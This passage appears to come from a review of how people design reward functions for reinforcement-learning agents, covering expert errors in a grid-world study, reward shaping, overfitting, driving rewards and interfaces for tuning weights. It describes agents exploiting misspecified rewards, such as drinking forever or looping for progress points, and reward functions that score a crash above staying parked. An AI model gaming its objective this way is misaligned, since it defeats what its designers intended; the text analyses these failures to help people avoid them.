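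Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when the food and water were on adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were on opposite corners, as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, where the longest walk is 16 steps, and four of them passed the opposite-corner test. After seeing them struggle, the researchers switched to a 4 × 4 grid, where the longest walk is 9 steps, and 10 of the remaining 18 passed.

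Some participants may never have seen the layout that made their reward fail. Each training run placed food and water in new random corners, and these were opposite each other one time in three. Somebody who trained three agents therefore had a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. A participant who never saw that layout was in the same position as Alice, whose flight-shopping assistant never bought a bad overnight flight while she was watching.

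### Rating states and forgetting that rewards add up

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by rating how good it is to be in each state. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1.0), being both is worst (−1.0), and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, so being only hungry (0.3) is better than being only thirsty (−0.35). This ranking of states is sensible, but the agent maximises its total reward, and it gets the most by standing at the water and drinking for the whole episode.

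Adding up the steps shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it collects 0.3 on every step. If it goes for food instead, and thirst holds off until it has arrived and then returns after the average ten steps, the trip looks like this:

| What the agent does | Its state | Steps | Reward per step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
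| Walks to the food | Hungry, not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats | Fed, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eats once more as thirst returns | Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back to the water | Hungry, thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinks | Hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | | 29 | | 2.65 |

If the agent spends the same 29 steps drinking, it collects 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. The trip in the table is also lucky, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Otherwise, the agent has to turn back without eating, losing a point per step. Averaged over lucky and unlucky trips, going for food earns about −0.08 per step.

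With the food three steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 per step for going and 0.30 for staying, which is almost a tie. So the same four numbers can work or fail badly depending on the distance to the food, which they don't include. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the trip in the table earns 10 points and drinking forever earns nothing.

P25 probably meant a reward of 0.3 as "fairly good", but the agent can collect it on every step without ever doing what P25 wanted. P25 didn't account for the number of steps, much as people giving importance ratings in decision analysis weigh two aims without thinking about the amounts involved.

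About 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23 also wrote the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. When food and water are in opposite corners, the agent earns the most under this reward by staying hungry and not thirsty. Knowing that rewards accumulate doesn't help much unless the designer also calculates the totals, and few people can do that in their heads when thirst is random and the length of the walk is unknown.

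Booth and colleagues conclude that ignoring accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the rewards failed, because it comes from sorting participants' remarks into themes. The percentages also imply that at least nine people rated states and still wrote a reward that passed in the hardest layout, so rating states seems risky but often harmless.

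### Rewards that guide the learner

Almost all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, which means they added rewards for behaviour that should lead to the goal, such as drinking. They didn't need to, because every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. But they had some reason to, since shaped rewards let many algorithms learn this task faster, and the researchers had promised a $10 bonus for the ten agents with the highest cumulative performance.

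There is a safe way to shape a reward. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards only the change in potential from one state to the next:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the delivery robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the destination in metres. Without discounting, the robot then gains a point for each metre it gets closer and loses a point for each metre it moves away, so going round in a circle earns nothing overall. If the designer rewards the metres gained but forgets to subtract points for the metres lost, the robot can collect points forever by rolling back and forth.

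With discounting, the extra terms cancel in pairs along the trajectory, leaving only −Φ(s₀) over an unlimited run, where s₀ is the starting state. Every trajectory from that state gets the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping preserves the whole ranking of trajectories with the same distribution of starting states.

Shaping by hand has no such guarantee. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a handcrafted subgoal reward that led to poor behaviour because of "reward bugs". An automatic design method fixed the problem using the same subgoals, so the fault was in the reward values rather than the choice of subgoals.

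Published research on self-driving cars has the same problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that at least 13 used reward shaping. Some gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to avoid an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely. Eight of them used shaping, and none of those eight said which part of the reward defined the goal and which part was there to help the learner.

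For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen because rewards for progress add up over a trip. Suppose a designer gives one point per 100 metres of progress and takes away 10 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car has earned 50 points by the halfway mark, so it has 40 after crashing, while the parked car has none.

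They also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward ranked driving below staying parked. In the earlier driving example, the break-even point was one crash in six trips. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

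Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. With a realistic penalty, a learner that still drives badly would learn to stay parked, since that would score better than driving, and it would get no further practice. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward but starting training with a small one and raising it as the driving improves. This would help the learner without changing the stated goal.

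All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Booth and colleagues overstate this by citing it as a finding about every paper in the survey. Trial and error probably helped, since Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the learned driving and suspect that the designers had already noticed any and removed them by tuning the reward. But someone watching a car drive fairly well can't tell whether its reward gives a crash a higher score than staying parked.

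### Tuning a reward to one learner

Trial and error has another cost, which is that the designer only sees how the reward works with the learner being used at the time. Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the contexts D₁ in which the designer tried it if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better over the wider range of contexts D:

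$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D_1] > \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D_1] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D] < \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D]$$

M is performance on the true goal, which in Hungry Thirsty is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

To find out how common this could be, they tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They trained ten agents per reward, ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the statistic underlying the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

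The correlations between reward rankings were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 for three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), and 0.11 for two learning rates, which control how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, two rewards kept their order about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

One of the rewards that Booth and colleagues retested, [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], shows how the discount factor can matter this much. It was the second-best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, with roughly 99,000 fed steps over 2,000 episodes, but at 0.5 it produced only about 10,000. Under this reward, a hungry agent that drinks goes from −0.05 per step to −0.1 until it reaches the food, which is at least five steps away on the 6 × 6 grid. A reward five steps away keeps 95% of its value at 0.99, which is enough to make up for the lower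 reward after drinking, but only 3% at 0.5, so the agent gets more discounted reward by staying thirsty.

Here, the lower discount factor changed which behaviour is best, so it altered the task as well as the learner. The learning-rate result is cleaner evidence of overfitting, because a learning rate affects only how the agent learns. Noise also explains some of the disagreement between rankings. When the researchers retrained the leading rewards 1,000 times each, the reward originally ranked first at a discount factor of 0.8 reached about 88,000 fed steps, while one from outside the original top three, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], reached about 107,000.

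That better reward depends only on whether the agent is fed, so it is the plain goal rescaled, with a small constant subtracted. It was also the best reward at 0.99 and about equal to the winner at 0.5, though it clearly lost at the higher learning rate. Booth and colleagues also tested 107 participant-written rewards with four different algorithms. The rankings again mostly disagreed, but [0, 0, 1, 1] itself came first with two of them. In this grid world, at least, rewards that stated only the goal held up better than most when the learner changed.

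Participants tried about four different rewards each, and often submitted one that was worse than another they had tried. Of the 22 who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier written a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 138,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 1,000.

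The 68% figure is probably too high as an estimate of overfitting. To count as clearly better, a reward had to win by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and it had to do so with only one of the three algorithms. On a stricter measure, which averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The formal definition of overfitting also requires that the final reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm and settings. Neither measure checks this, so some of these participants may just have chosen a poor reward.

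Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair when a team tunes the reward using its own algorithm, because this puts other algorithms at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the problem and another that the designer may tune freely as a setting of the learner.

### When the exact weights matter little

All the evidence about how experts behave comes from this one grid world, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. The problem is unusual because the true goal is a single number that everybody knows. Real designers seldom have that advantage, but they usually have more than an hour, and some now ask a language model for a first draft, so the failure rates could be higher or lower elsewhere.

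In some tasks, a much wider range of weights works. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, the study of simulated arm movements, trained more than 500 policies with different weights on three terms: the distance from the fingertip to its target, a bonus for completing the task, and physical effort. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Without an effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success. The larger weights only slowed the learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. With a weight of 0.25 or less, the finger usually went to the button but failed to press it.

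The weight of the bonus mattered more in a task where the finger had to follow a moving ball. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the tracking worse. The researchers suspect this is because the arm received the bonus on every step that the finger was inside the ball, so the total grew much larger than the single bonus for pressing a button.

The weights also matter less when the terms favour the same behaviour. In the button task, the distance term draws the finger towards the button that earns the bonus, so raising either weight changes little. An effort penalty works against both terms, and with three of the four effort formulas, weights above 10 stopped the arm from completing the task. In Hungry Thirsty, rewarding the absence of thirst creates two difficulties. This reward favours staying at the water while the reward for eating favours leaving it, and the agent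 can collect the reward for not being thirsty on every step.

Some of the contrast comes from how the two studies measured success. The arm study counted pressed buttons, whereas Booth and colleagues required a reward to produce the best possible result in every layout. The arm researchers also picked the three terms themselves and varied one weight at a time around settings that already worked. They found that many weights are good enough once the right terms are in place. Without either the distance term or the bonus, success in the button task stayed below 25%.

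Designers can check for the more dangerous kind of task before training. For each positive reward, they can calculate how much the agent would collect by repeating the rewarded behaviour until time runs out, and compare that with what it would collect by doing the task properly. Under P25's reward, an agent that never eats would collect 200 × 0.3 = 60 points.

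## Can people without technical training write rewards?

People without technical training can often tell a robot what to achieve in a simple task. In one small comparison, they did so about as accurately with points as with goals, which are conditions that the system should make true, such as "the cup is in the kitchen". But in the two main studies, people rarely had to decide how much of one aim to give up for another.

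### Programming a household robot

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether ordinary users could set up a learning problem for a robot. They analysed the work of 409 people recruited online. About a third had taken a programming course or tutorial, and 7.6% had some experience of reinforcement learning. Each person used one of four interfaces to program a simulated robot for three of ten household tasks.

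All the interfaces showed a house with four rooms, beside a space where participants dragged blocks together to make a program. In the tutorial, the robot had to take a toy from the kitchen to the playroom. With the Goal-MDP interface (MDP stands for Markov decision process), participants joined the blocks "I am in the playroom" and "a toy is in the room" with an "and", pressed a button and watched what the robot did. With the Full-MDP interface, they wrote the same goal and also listed every action the robot might need and every fact it might have to check, such as whether its hands were empty.

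The two comparison groups used more traditional methods. In sequential programming, people wrote the steps in order, with loops and conditions where necessary. In trigger-action programming, they wrote if-then rules, such as "if you enter a room with a toy, pick it up."

Participants gave each goal a high, medium or low priority instead of typing in a reward, and the software turned these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Ayalew and colleagues chose this design because they worried that setting numeric rewards, which even experts struggle with, would overwhelm end users.

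| Interface | Correct programs | Minutes per task | Blocks used | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72% | 4.8 | 6.2 | 68 |
| Trigger-action | 68% | 4.3 | 10.2 | 69 |
| Goal-MDP | 60% | 5.3 | 2.8 | 62 |
| Full-MDP | 51% | 5.3 | 8.7 | 54 |

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire. Full-MDP did worst on correctness and usability. Goal-MDP users wrote significantly fewer correct programs than people who listed the steps (p = 0.010), although Ayalew and colleagues describe Goal-MDP as similar to the two traditional methods. Goal-MDP programs were much shorter but took no less time to write. The percentages may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded 53 people who submitted empty programs, some of whom may have given up.

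Goals should help most when a step-by-step program would have to cover many cases, such as when a toy could be in any room. Ayalew and colleagues report that Goal-MDP beat trigger-action programming on the toy task, but the task-by-task comparison in the supplement to *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* shows no significant difference between the two methods on that task.

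### Where the goals went wrong

Fifty Goal-MDP users submitted at least one incorrect program. Seventeen of them had written a goal for every step instead of for the final result, and ten had misunderstood what the robot could sense. The robot perceives only the room it is in and remembers nothing, so the goal for clearing mail off the porch has to be that the robot is on the porch and sees no mail there. Someone who thinks of the task as getting the mail into the kitchen will write a different goal. Goal-MDP users did significantly worse on this task than both traditional groups.

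Another 15 failed to set a clear order of priority. Only one of the ten tasks tested this. The robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in, so avoiding the person had to take priority over being in the kitchen. If the researchers spread the tasks evenly, about 30 Goal-MDP users had this task, and about half of them got the priorities wrong. The task itself may be hard, since results on it didn't differ significantly between the four interfaces. Still, it is the closest task in the study to a trade-off, and many people had trouble with it even without having to assign numbers.

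The priority levels also set trade-offs that the participants never saw. They were told in the tutorial that the robot would choose the higher-priority goal if it couldn't meet both. That isn't always true with rewards of 5 and 3. At a discount factor of 0.92, which the researchers used when they timed the software, 3 points per step starting now are worth more than 5 points per step starting seven steps from now, because 5 × 0.92⁷ is about 2.8. This probably made no difference in a four-room house, but in a larger building the robot could choose the lower-priority goal.

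### Goals and points side by side

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) directly compared how people write goals and rewards. In the main study, 15 participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. After each video, they had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward with numerical values.

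To write a goal, participants chose which of six or seven listed facts the robot should make true. To write a reward, they filled in a grid with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, a score of 50 in the cell for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points for finishing with the suitcase in its hand. With four or five actions, the grid had 24 to 35 cells.

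Rani and colleagues then ran two variants of the writing study and a separate study in which people saw an objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos.

| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Writing, with clearer videos | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Writing, with scores for facts only | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
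| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

In the main study, people did much better with rewards than with goals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. No behaviour can satisfy a goal that requires the suitcase to be in the robot's hand and on the floor at the same time. A reward can cover both steps, since the robot can collect points for picking up the suitcase and more points for putting it down.

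Participants in the household study made much the same mistake when they wrote a goal for every step. People seem to describe how they would do the task, even when the form asks only for the result. When Rani and colleagues added animations showing which facts had stopped being true, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. Only five people took part in that variant, but such a large rise suggests much of the original difficulty came from the presentation.

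An interface could also correct the mistake afterwards. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, give the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the patient is in the corridor, a robot that follows the instructions literally will walk past the patient to the empty room first. Their interface removes steps that the robot can work out for itself, asks the user whether each remaining action matters or only its result, and lets the user relax the order of the steps. Li and Porfirio report that, in a crowdsourced study, the approach helped users refine their instructions.

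In the variant in the table's third row, people scored facts alone, without actions, and only for the suitcase task. They got 67% of their rewards right, compared with 47% for people who wrote rewards with actions. These figures don't support Rani and colleagues' conclusion that having actions in the grid had made rewards easier to write, although the studies are hard to compare because they used different people and different sets of tasks.

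In the main study, 13 of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify than rewards. Specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, while specifying a reward took 149. On the NASA Task Load Index's mental demand scale (0 to 20 in this study), goals scored 9.4 and rewards 12.7. The significance tests treat each person's three answers as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. But the gaps in time and mental demand also appeared in the variant with one answer per person.

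People also seem to have felt more successful with goals, even though they made more mistakes with them. They rated their performance 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards, where a higher score apparently meant greater success. A designer who chooses the interface that people say they like could therefore end up with the less accurate one.

### What a goal leaves out

A goal is enough when the person cares only about the result. If a cup is in the bedroom, the person can state that it should be in the kitchen, and a planner will usually look for the shortest way to move it there.

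Suppose the robot has to pick up toys while a child sleeps in the next room. Working fast takes 20 minutes and has a 50% chance of waking the child. Working quietly takes 40 minutes and has a 10% chance. If the goal is "no toys on the floor", the robot will work fast, because that is the shorter plan. If the goal is "no toys on the floor and the child is asleep", a robot that maximises the chance of success will work quietly. But it would also spend five hours on the job if that cut the chance of waking the child from 10% to 9%.

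A parent would want something in between, which requires a number. If each minute costs 1 point and waking the child costs w points, the expected rewards are:

- Fast: −20 − 0.5w
- Quiet: −40 − 0.1w

The robot should work quietly if w is greater than 50, that is, if waking the child is worse than 50 extra minutes of tidying. Ranking the two aims wouldn't provide this number. Some planners let the user attach numerical penalties to actions, but then the user is setting weights again.

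A reward can also influence how the robot reaches the result. Given only a destination, a planner that looks for the shortest plan won't take the longer route through the hall, but a penalty for crossing the living room can make it do so. Rani and colleagues prove that some behaviours fit a reward but no goal. However, their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good, so it doesn't show that a reward can single out the behaviour the person wants.

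They also explain how to turn any goal into a reward, by giving points for each goal fact that is true when the robot exits the task. This can fail for goals with several parts. Suppose the robot should put the cup in the kitchen and finish at its charger, and each fact is worth 50 points. A robot that starts at the charger can exit at once and collect 50. If the full job takes seven steps and the discount factor is 0.9, completing it is worth only 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 48, so the robot does slightly better by ignoring the cup. Giving points only when both facts are true would solve the problem.

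Rewards have limits too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual kind, which depends only on the current state and action, can't express certain tasks. For example, it can't reward a robot for visiting every room once if the state doesn't record where the robot has been. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) argues more generally that treating every goal as reward maximisation seems inadequate for people who have to explain their goals to machines.

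### Does equal accuracy mean that rewards suit lay users?

*Goals vs. Rewards* shows that people without training can understand a table of points. It provides much less evidence about whether they can set weights, because its tasks had almost no trade-offs. If the only reward is for exiting with the suitcase in the right place, 5 points and 500 points produce the same behaviour. Participants mainly had to work out which cells to fill in, and seldom how large the numbers should be.

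The tasks also left out the endless rewards that were a problem for many experts in the food-and-water grid. Rani and colleagues say their agents couldn't get stuck in loops and that nothing in the environments happened by chance. Participants also worked from an assigned target, the behaviour in the video, instead of their own preferences.

The evidence for equal accuracy is also weak. With 10 correct answers out of 15, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way, so a large difference between goals and rewards could go unnoticed. The two forms were also scored slightly differently. A reward counted as correct even if it allowed behaviours other than the one in the video, while a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study were of this looser kind, but rewards would still have been ahead without them, by 17 to 8.

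A better test would give people two conflicting aims and check the reward in situations where the right choice depends on how much weight each aim gets. The toy-tidying robot task would work if participants also had to account for a heavier sleeper or a bigger mess. Studies in which crowd workers tune weights with sliders come closer to this.

### Setting objectives for software agents

Research on software agents has produced some evidence on trade-offs, mostly without asking people for weights. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent given only the instructions predicted 71% of a person's later choices, and one given only the 13 earlier choices predicted 74%, so written instructions worked nearly as well on average. But as with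 goals and rewards, people were poor judges of which method worked for them. When they had to decide which agent should act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

The form of the instructions may also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report die rolls, either themselves or through a machine, in a task where cheating could earn them more money. One group instructed the machine with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, and about 75% when they gave the machine an explicit rule for each roll. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence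 promotes dishonesty*, over 80% cheated when they set a goal with the dial. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out any particular lie. The dial was easy to use, but the settings people chose may reflect the interface as much as how they weigh honesty against money.

People who choose from a menu of ready-made objectives don't have to set any numbers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), participants played sellers who could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. The most popular choices were a self-interested objective and one that favoured efficiency, while 20% chose one that was averse to inequality. Participants chose similar objectives whatever the rules of the market. The researchers take this as a sign that the sellers didn't foresee how the objectives and the rules would interact, so people choosing from a menu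 still have to predict how the model will behave.

Some people would rather not give an agent a complete objective. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants discussed agents that would represent their households' energy preferences. They liked the idea, and one said they would be "quite happy" to let AI find the best tariff. But at first they all preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it. If a user states a preference badly, an agent like this first makes a bad suggestion, which the user can turn down.

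## Which interfaces help people tune weights?

Interfaces that check a person's weights against examples of good and bad behaviour seem to help most. In two small studies, specialists chose or wrote better rewards when they could see a score for how well the rewards fit such examples. Plain sliders are pleasant to use but leave the hard part to the person. Some other tools let people pick a finished result without setting any weights, which may be easier, but there is less evidence about how well people do with them.

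### Why each extra slider makes tuning harder

People can move a slider quickly, but it is hard for them to know which slider to move and how far, because they have to remember what the robot did at earlier settings and guess which weight caused the latest fault. With more than one slider, fixing one fault can also cause another.

Suppose the office in the delivery example has a lift that people are always waiting for. Route C uses the lift, takes 11 minutes and avoids close passes. The designer charges *l* points for using the lift, so the rewards are −10 − 2w for route A, −14 for route B and −11 − *l* for route C. The designer wants the robot to take route B and adjusts one slider at a time:

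| Settings | Route A | Route B | Route C | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, *l* = 0 | −12 | −14 | −11 | C |
| w = 1, *l* = 2 | −12 | −14 | −13 | A |
| w = 3, *l* = 2 | −16 | −14 | −13 | C |
| w = 3, *l* = 4 | −16 | −14 | −15 | B |

Each change is a sensible response to what the robot just did, but the designer has to go back to the lift slider after apparently fixing the problem. At *l* = 2, the robot avoided the lift only because route A still had a low penalty. Once the designer increased the penalty for close passes, the lift became the best choice again.

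The number of possible settings also grows exponentially with the number of sliders. With ten positions per slider, two sliders have 100 combinations and eight have 100 million, of which a person can try only a tiny fraction.

A slider also needs a minimum and a maximum, and the designer may not know what range makes sense. When 11 practitioners tuned the Lunar Lander reward, their final weights for a safe landing ranged from 5 to 10,000. The positions for 5 and 50 would be almost indistinguishable on a linear slider that goes up to 10,000.

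### Sliders with more feedback

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) adds several aids to the basic slider. The software trains simulated people, with realistic muscles and joints, to point at targets and press buttons. A designer could use it to compare layouts for a public display before building one. The reward has four weighted terms: the distance to the targets, a bonus for each target reached, a bonus for finishing the whole task, and a penalty for muscular effort.

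The designer works through these steps:

1. Place the targets and check them in a preview.
2. Set the four weights. The reward equation on the screen changes with every adjustment, and hints give the lowest and highest value each term can take.
3. Start the training and watch a separate graph for each term.
4. Watch a video of the result and revise the weights.

The hints help with the range problem, since a weight of 5 means little unless the designer knows whether the term runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The separate graphs help designers find the cause of a fault. For instance, if the simulated person barely moves, the graphs can show that the effort penalty outweighs everything else.

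MyoInteract also learned a standard pointing task in 36 minutes with its default settings, while its predecessor took 6.9 hours on the same computer. This speed may matter more than the screen layout, because a designer who waits seven hours for each result can't try many weights.

Twelve researchers in human–computer interaction, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, tried the software in a workshop. After a 20-minute tutorial, each had 15 minutes to set up a task and start training. Training took 20 to 60 minutes, and everyone completed a run. On average, they rated the ease of setting up the task 3.6 out of 5 and the ease of judging the result 3.8. One liked that with sliders they "could easily adjust values without needing to type or remember specific commands".

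The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show that this interface works better than another. It also provides little evidence about whether novices can find good weights, because participants could start from a ready-made example as long as they changed at least two task settings, and they didn't have to change the reward. Most were satisfied with the result, but the improvements they suggested were mostly changes to the reward weights, for example to make the movements less jerky. One asked for a preview of what a change would do before training. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that the weights still need careful tuning, because poorly balanced weights can slow down training or produce unintended behaviour.

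### Choosing a finished result

Instead of setting weights and waiting to see what happens, a person can look at the possible results first and choose one. Hayes and colleagues recommend this when people can't state their preferences in advance, and call it the decision support scenario. It works like this:

1. The software computes many policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. It keeps a separate total for each aim.
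2. It discards every policy that another policy matches or beats on all aims, with a clear win on at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto front.
3. The person looks at the outcomes and picks one.
4. The system carries out the chosen policy.

The first office building, without the lift, might have two more routes, each with one close pass. Route D takes 13 minutes and route E takes 15. Route B is faster than route E and has fewer close passes, so the software discards route E. The person then chooses between 10 minutes with two passes (A), 13 minutes with one (D), and 14 minutes with none (B).

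Someone whose parcels must arrive within 13 minutes, and who wants as few close passes as possible, would choose route D. No slider setting can produce this choice, because route D scores −13 − w, which beats route A only if w is above 3 and route B only if w is below 1. A designer moving the slider would see the robot switch straight from route A to route B, and might conclude that route D didn't exist.

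If the robot alternates between routes A and B, it averages 12 minutes and one close pass, which is better than route D. That would suit someone who cares about the average over many trips, but not the person with the 13-minute limit, because every second parcel would be late. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise finding out whether the person cares about the average or about each run before computing the options.

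Keeping the aims separate also makes it easier to find out why a system did something. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has only a single reward, the answer is that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, which doesn't help the owner understand the choice. With separate totals, the answer could be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the robot's prediction, by saying the risk to the dog was lower than that, or its weights, by saying a small bump matters less than a vase.

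Hayes and colleagues also describe two studies of the same engineering problem, in which a controller had to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second examined several ways of combining the aims, and some of its controllers were better than the first study's. This suggests that people who tune a single reward can stop too early, but it doesn't show how well they choose when they see all the options.

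Which interface helps most probably depends on how many options and aims there are. With two aims, the whole front fits on one graph. With more aims, the front can become too large to compute or look through. One analysis that Hayes and colleagues cite lists 17 aims for buying a single tank. For large fronts, they suggest having the person compare pairs of options while software estimates which option the person would like best.

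Shaikh and Goodrich's Adverb Palette (2017) is an interface for trading off three aims. It is based on an artist's palette, so the user picks a blend of the aims visually instead of entering three weights.

### Exploring a map of behaviours

*Interactive Reward Tuning*, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, lets the user explore many behaviours at once while still showing the weights that produced them. The design follows a rule from data visualisation research: give an overview first, then let people zoom in and filter, and show details on request.

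Before the user starts, the software trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so it can show the behaviour for any set of weights without training again. It then tries many random sets of weights and draws a map with a dot for each resulting behaviour, placing similar behaviours close together.

The user selects a group of dots, and the software displays their weights, a few sample videos, and graphs of how the robot moved over time. If the graphs lie close together, the behaviours are nearly the same and a few videos are enough to judge them all. If the graphs are spread out, the user can filter the group or select a smaller one. Once the user has found good weights, the software trains the policy further with them.

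Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated two-legged robot that has to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map has two main clusters. In the larger one, the weights on straight legs and a straight torso are high, and the robot keeps its body straight and falls down. In the other, the weights on thigh angle and closeness to the ground are high, and the robot attempts the splits but sometimes tips over or bends its knees.

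The user can remove those failures without watching every video. When the robot tips over, its torso ends close to the ground, so the user filters out runs where the torso's final height is near zero. A second filter keeps only runs where both knees are straight at the end. The user then looks at the few remaining behaviours one at a time and chooses weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

Shi and colleagues evaluated the new method only on simulated users, who searched for a target among 200 random points on a flat map. With the new method, the simulated user compared two clusters, chose the one that was better on average, and repeated this inside the chosen cluster until one point was left. The researchers scored the result by its closeness to the target, with 1 as a perfect score. The new method reached about 0.95 with one model of how users make mistakes and 0.97 with another, using 15 queries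 on average. Ordinary comparisons between two behaviours reached 0.93 and 0.90.

These results probably overstate how well the new method works. The simulation counted a choice between two clusters as one query, the same as a choice between two single behaviours, but a real person choosing between clusters would have to watch several videos and read the graphs. The simulation also assumed that distance on the map measures exactly how much the user cares about a difference. But in the splits example, a run with bent knees could be very close to a perfect one on the map. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users need some skill in visual analysis, and that teaching them could take longer than answering the comparisons.

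### Scoring weights against ranked examples

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the designer's current reward agrees with a person's preferences. A person who knows the task compares or ranks a set of example trajectories. The software then calculates each trajectory's return under the designer's reward and counts how often the returns put a pair of trajectories in the same order as the person did. The robot doesn't have to learn anything first, so the score can update as soon as the designer changes a weight.

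Muslimani and colleagues define the score as

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person.

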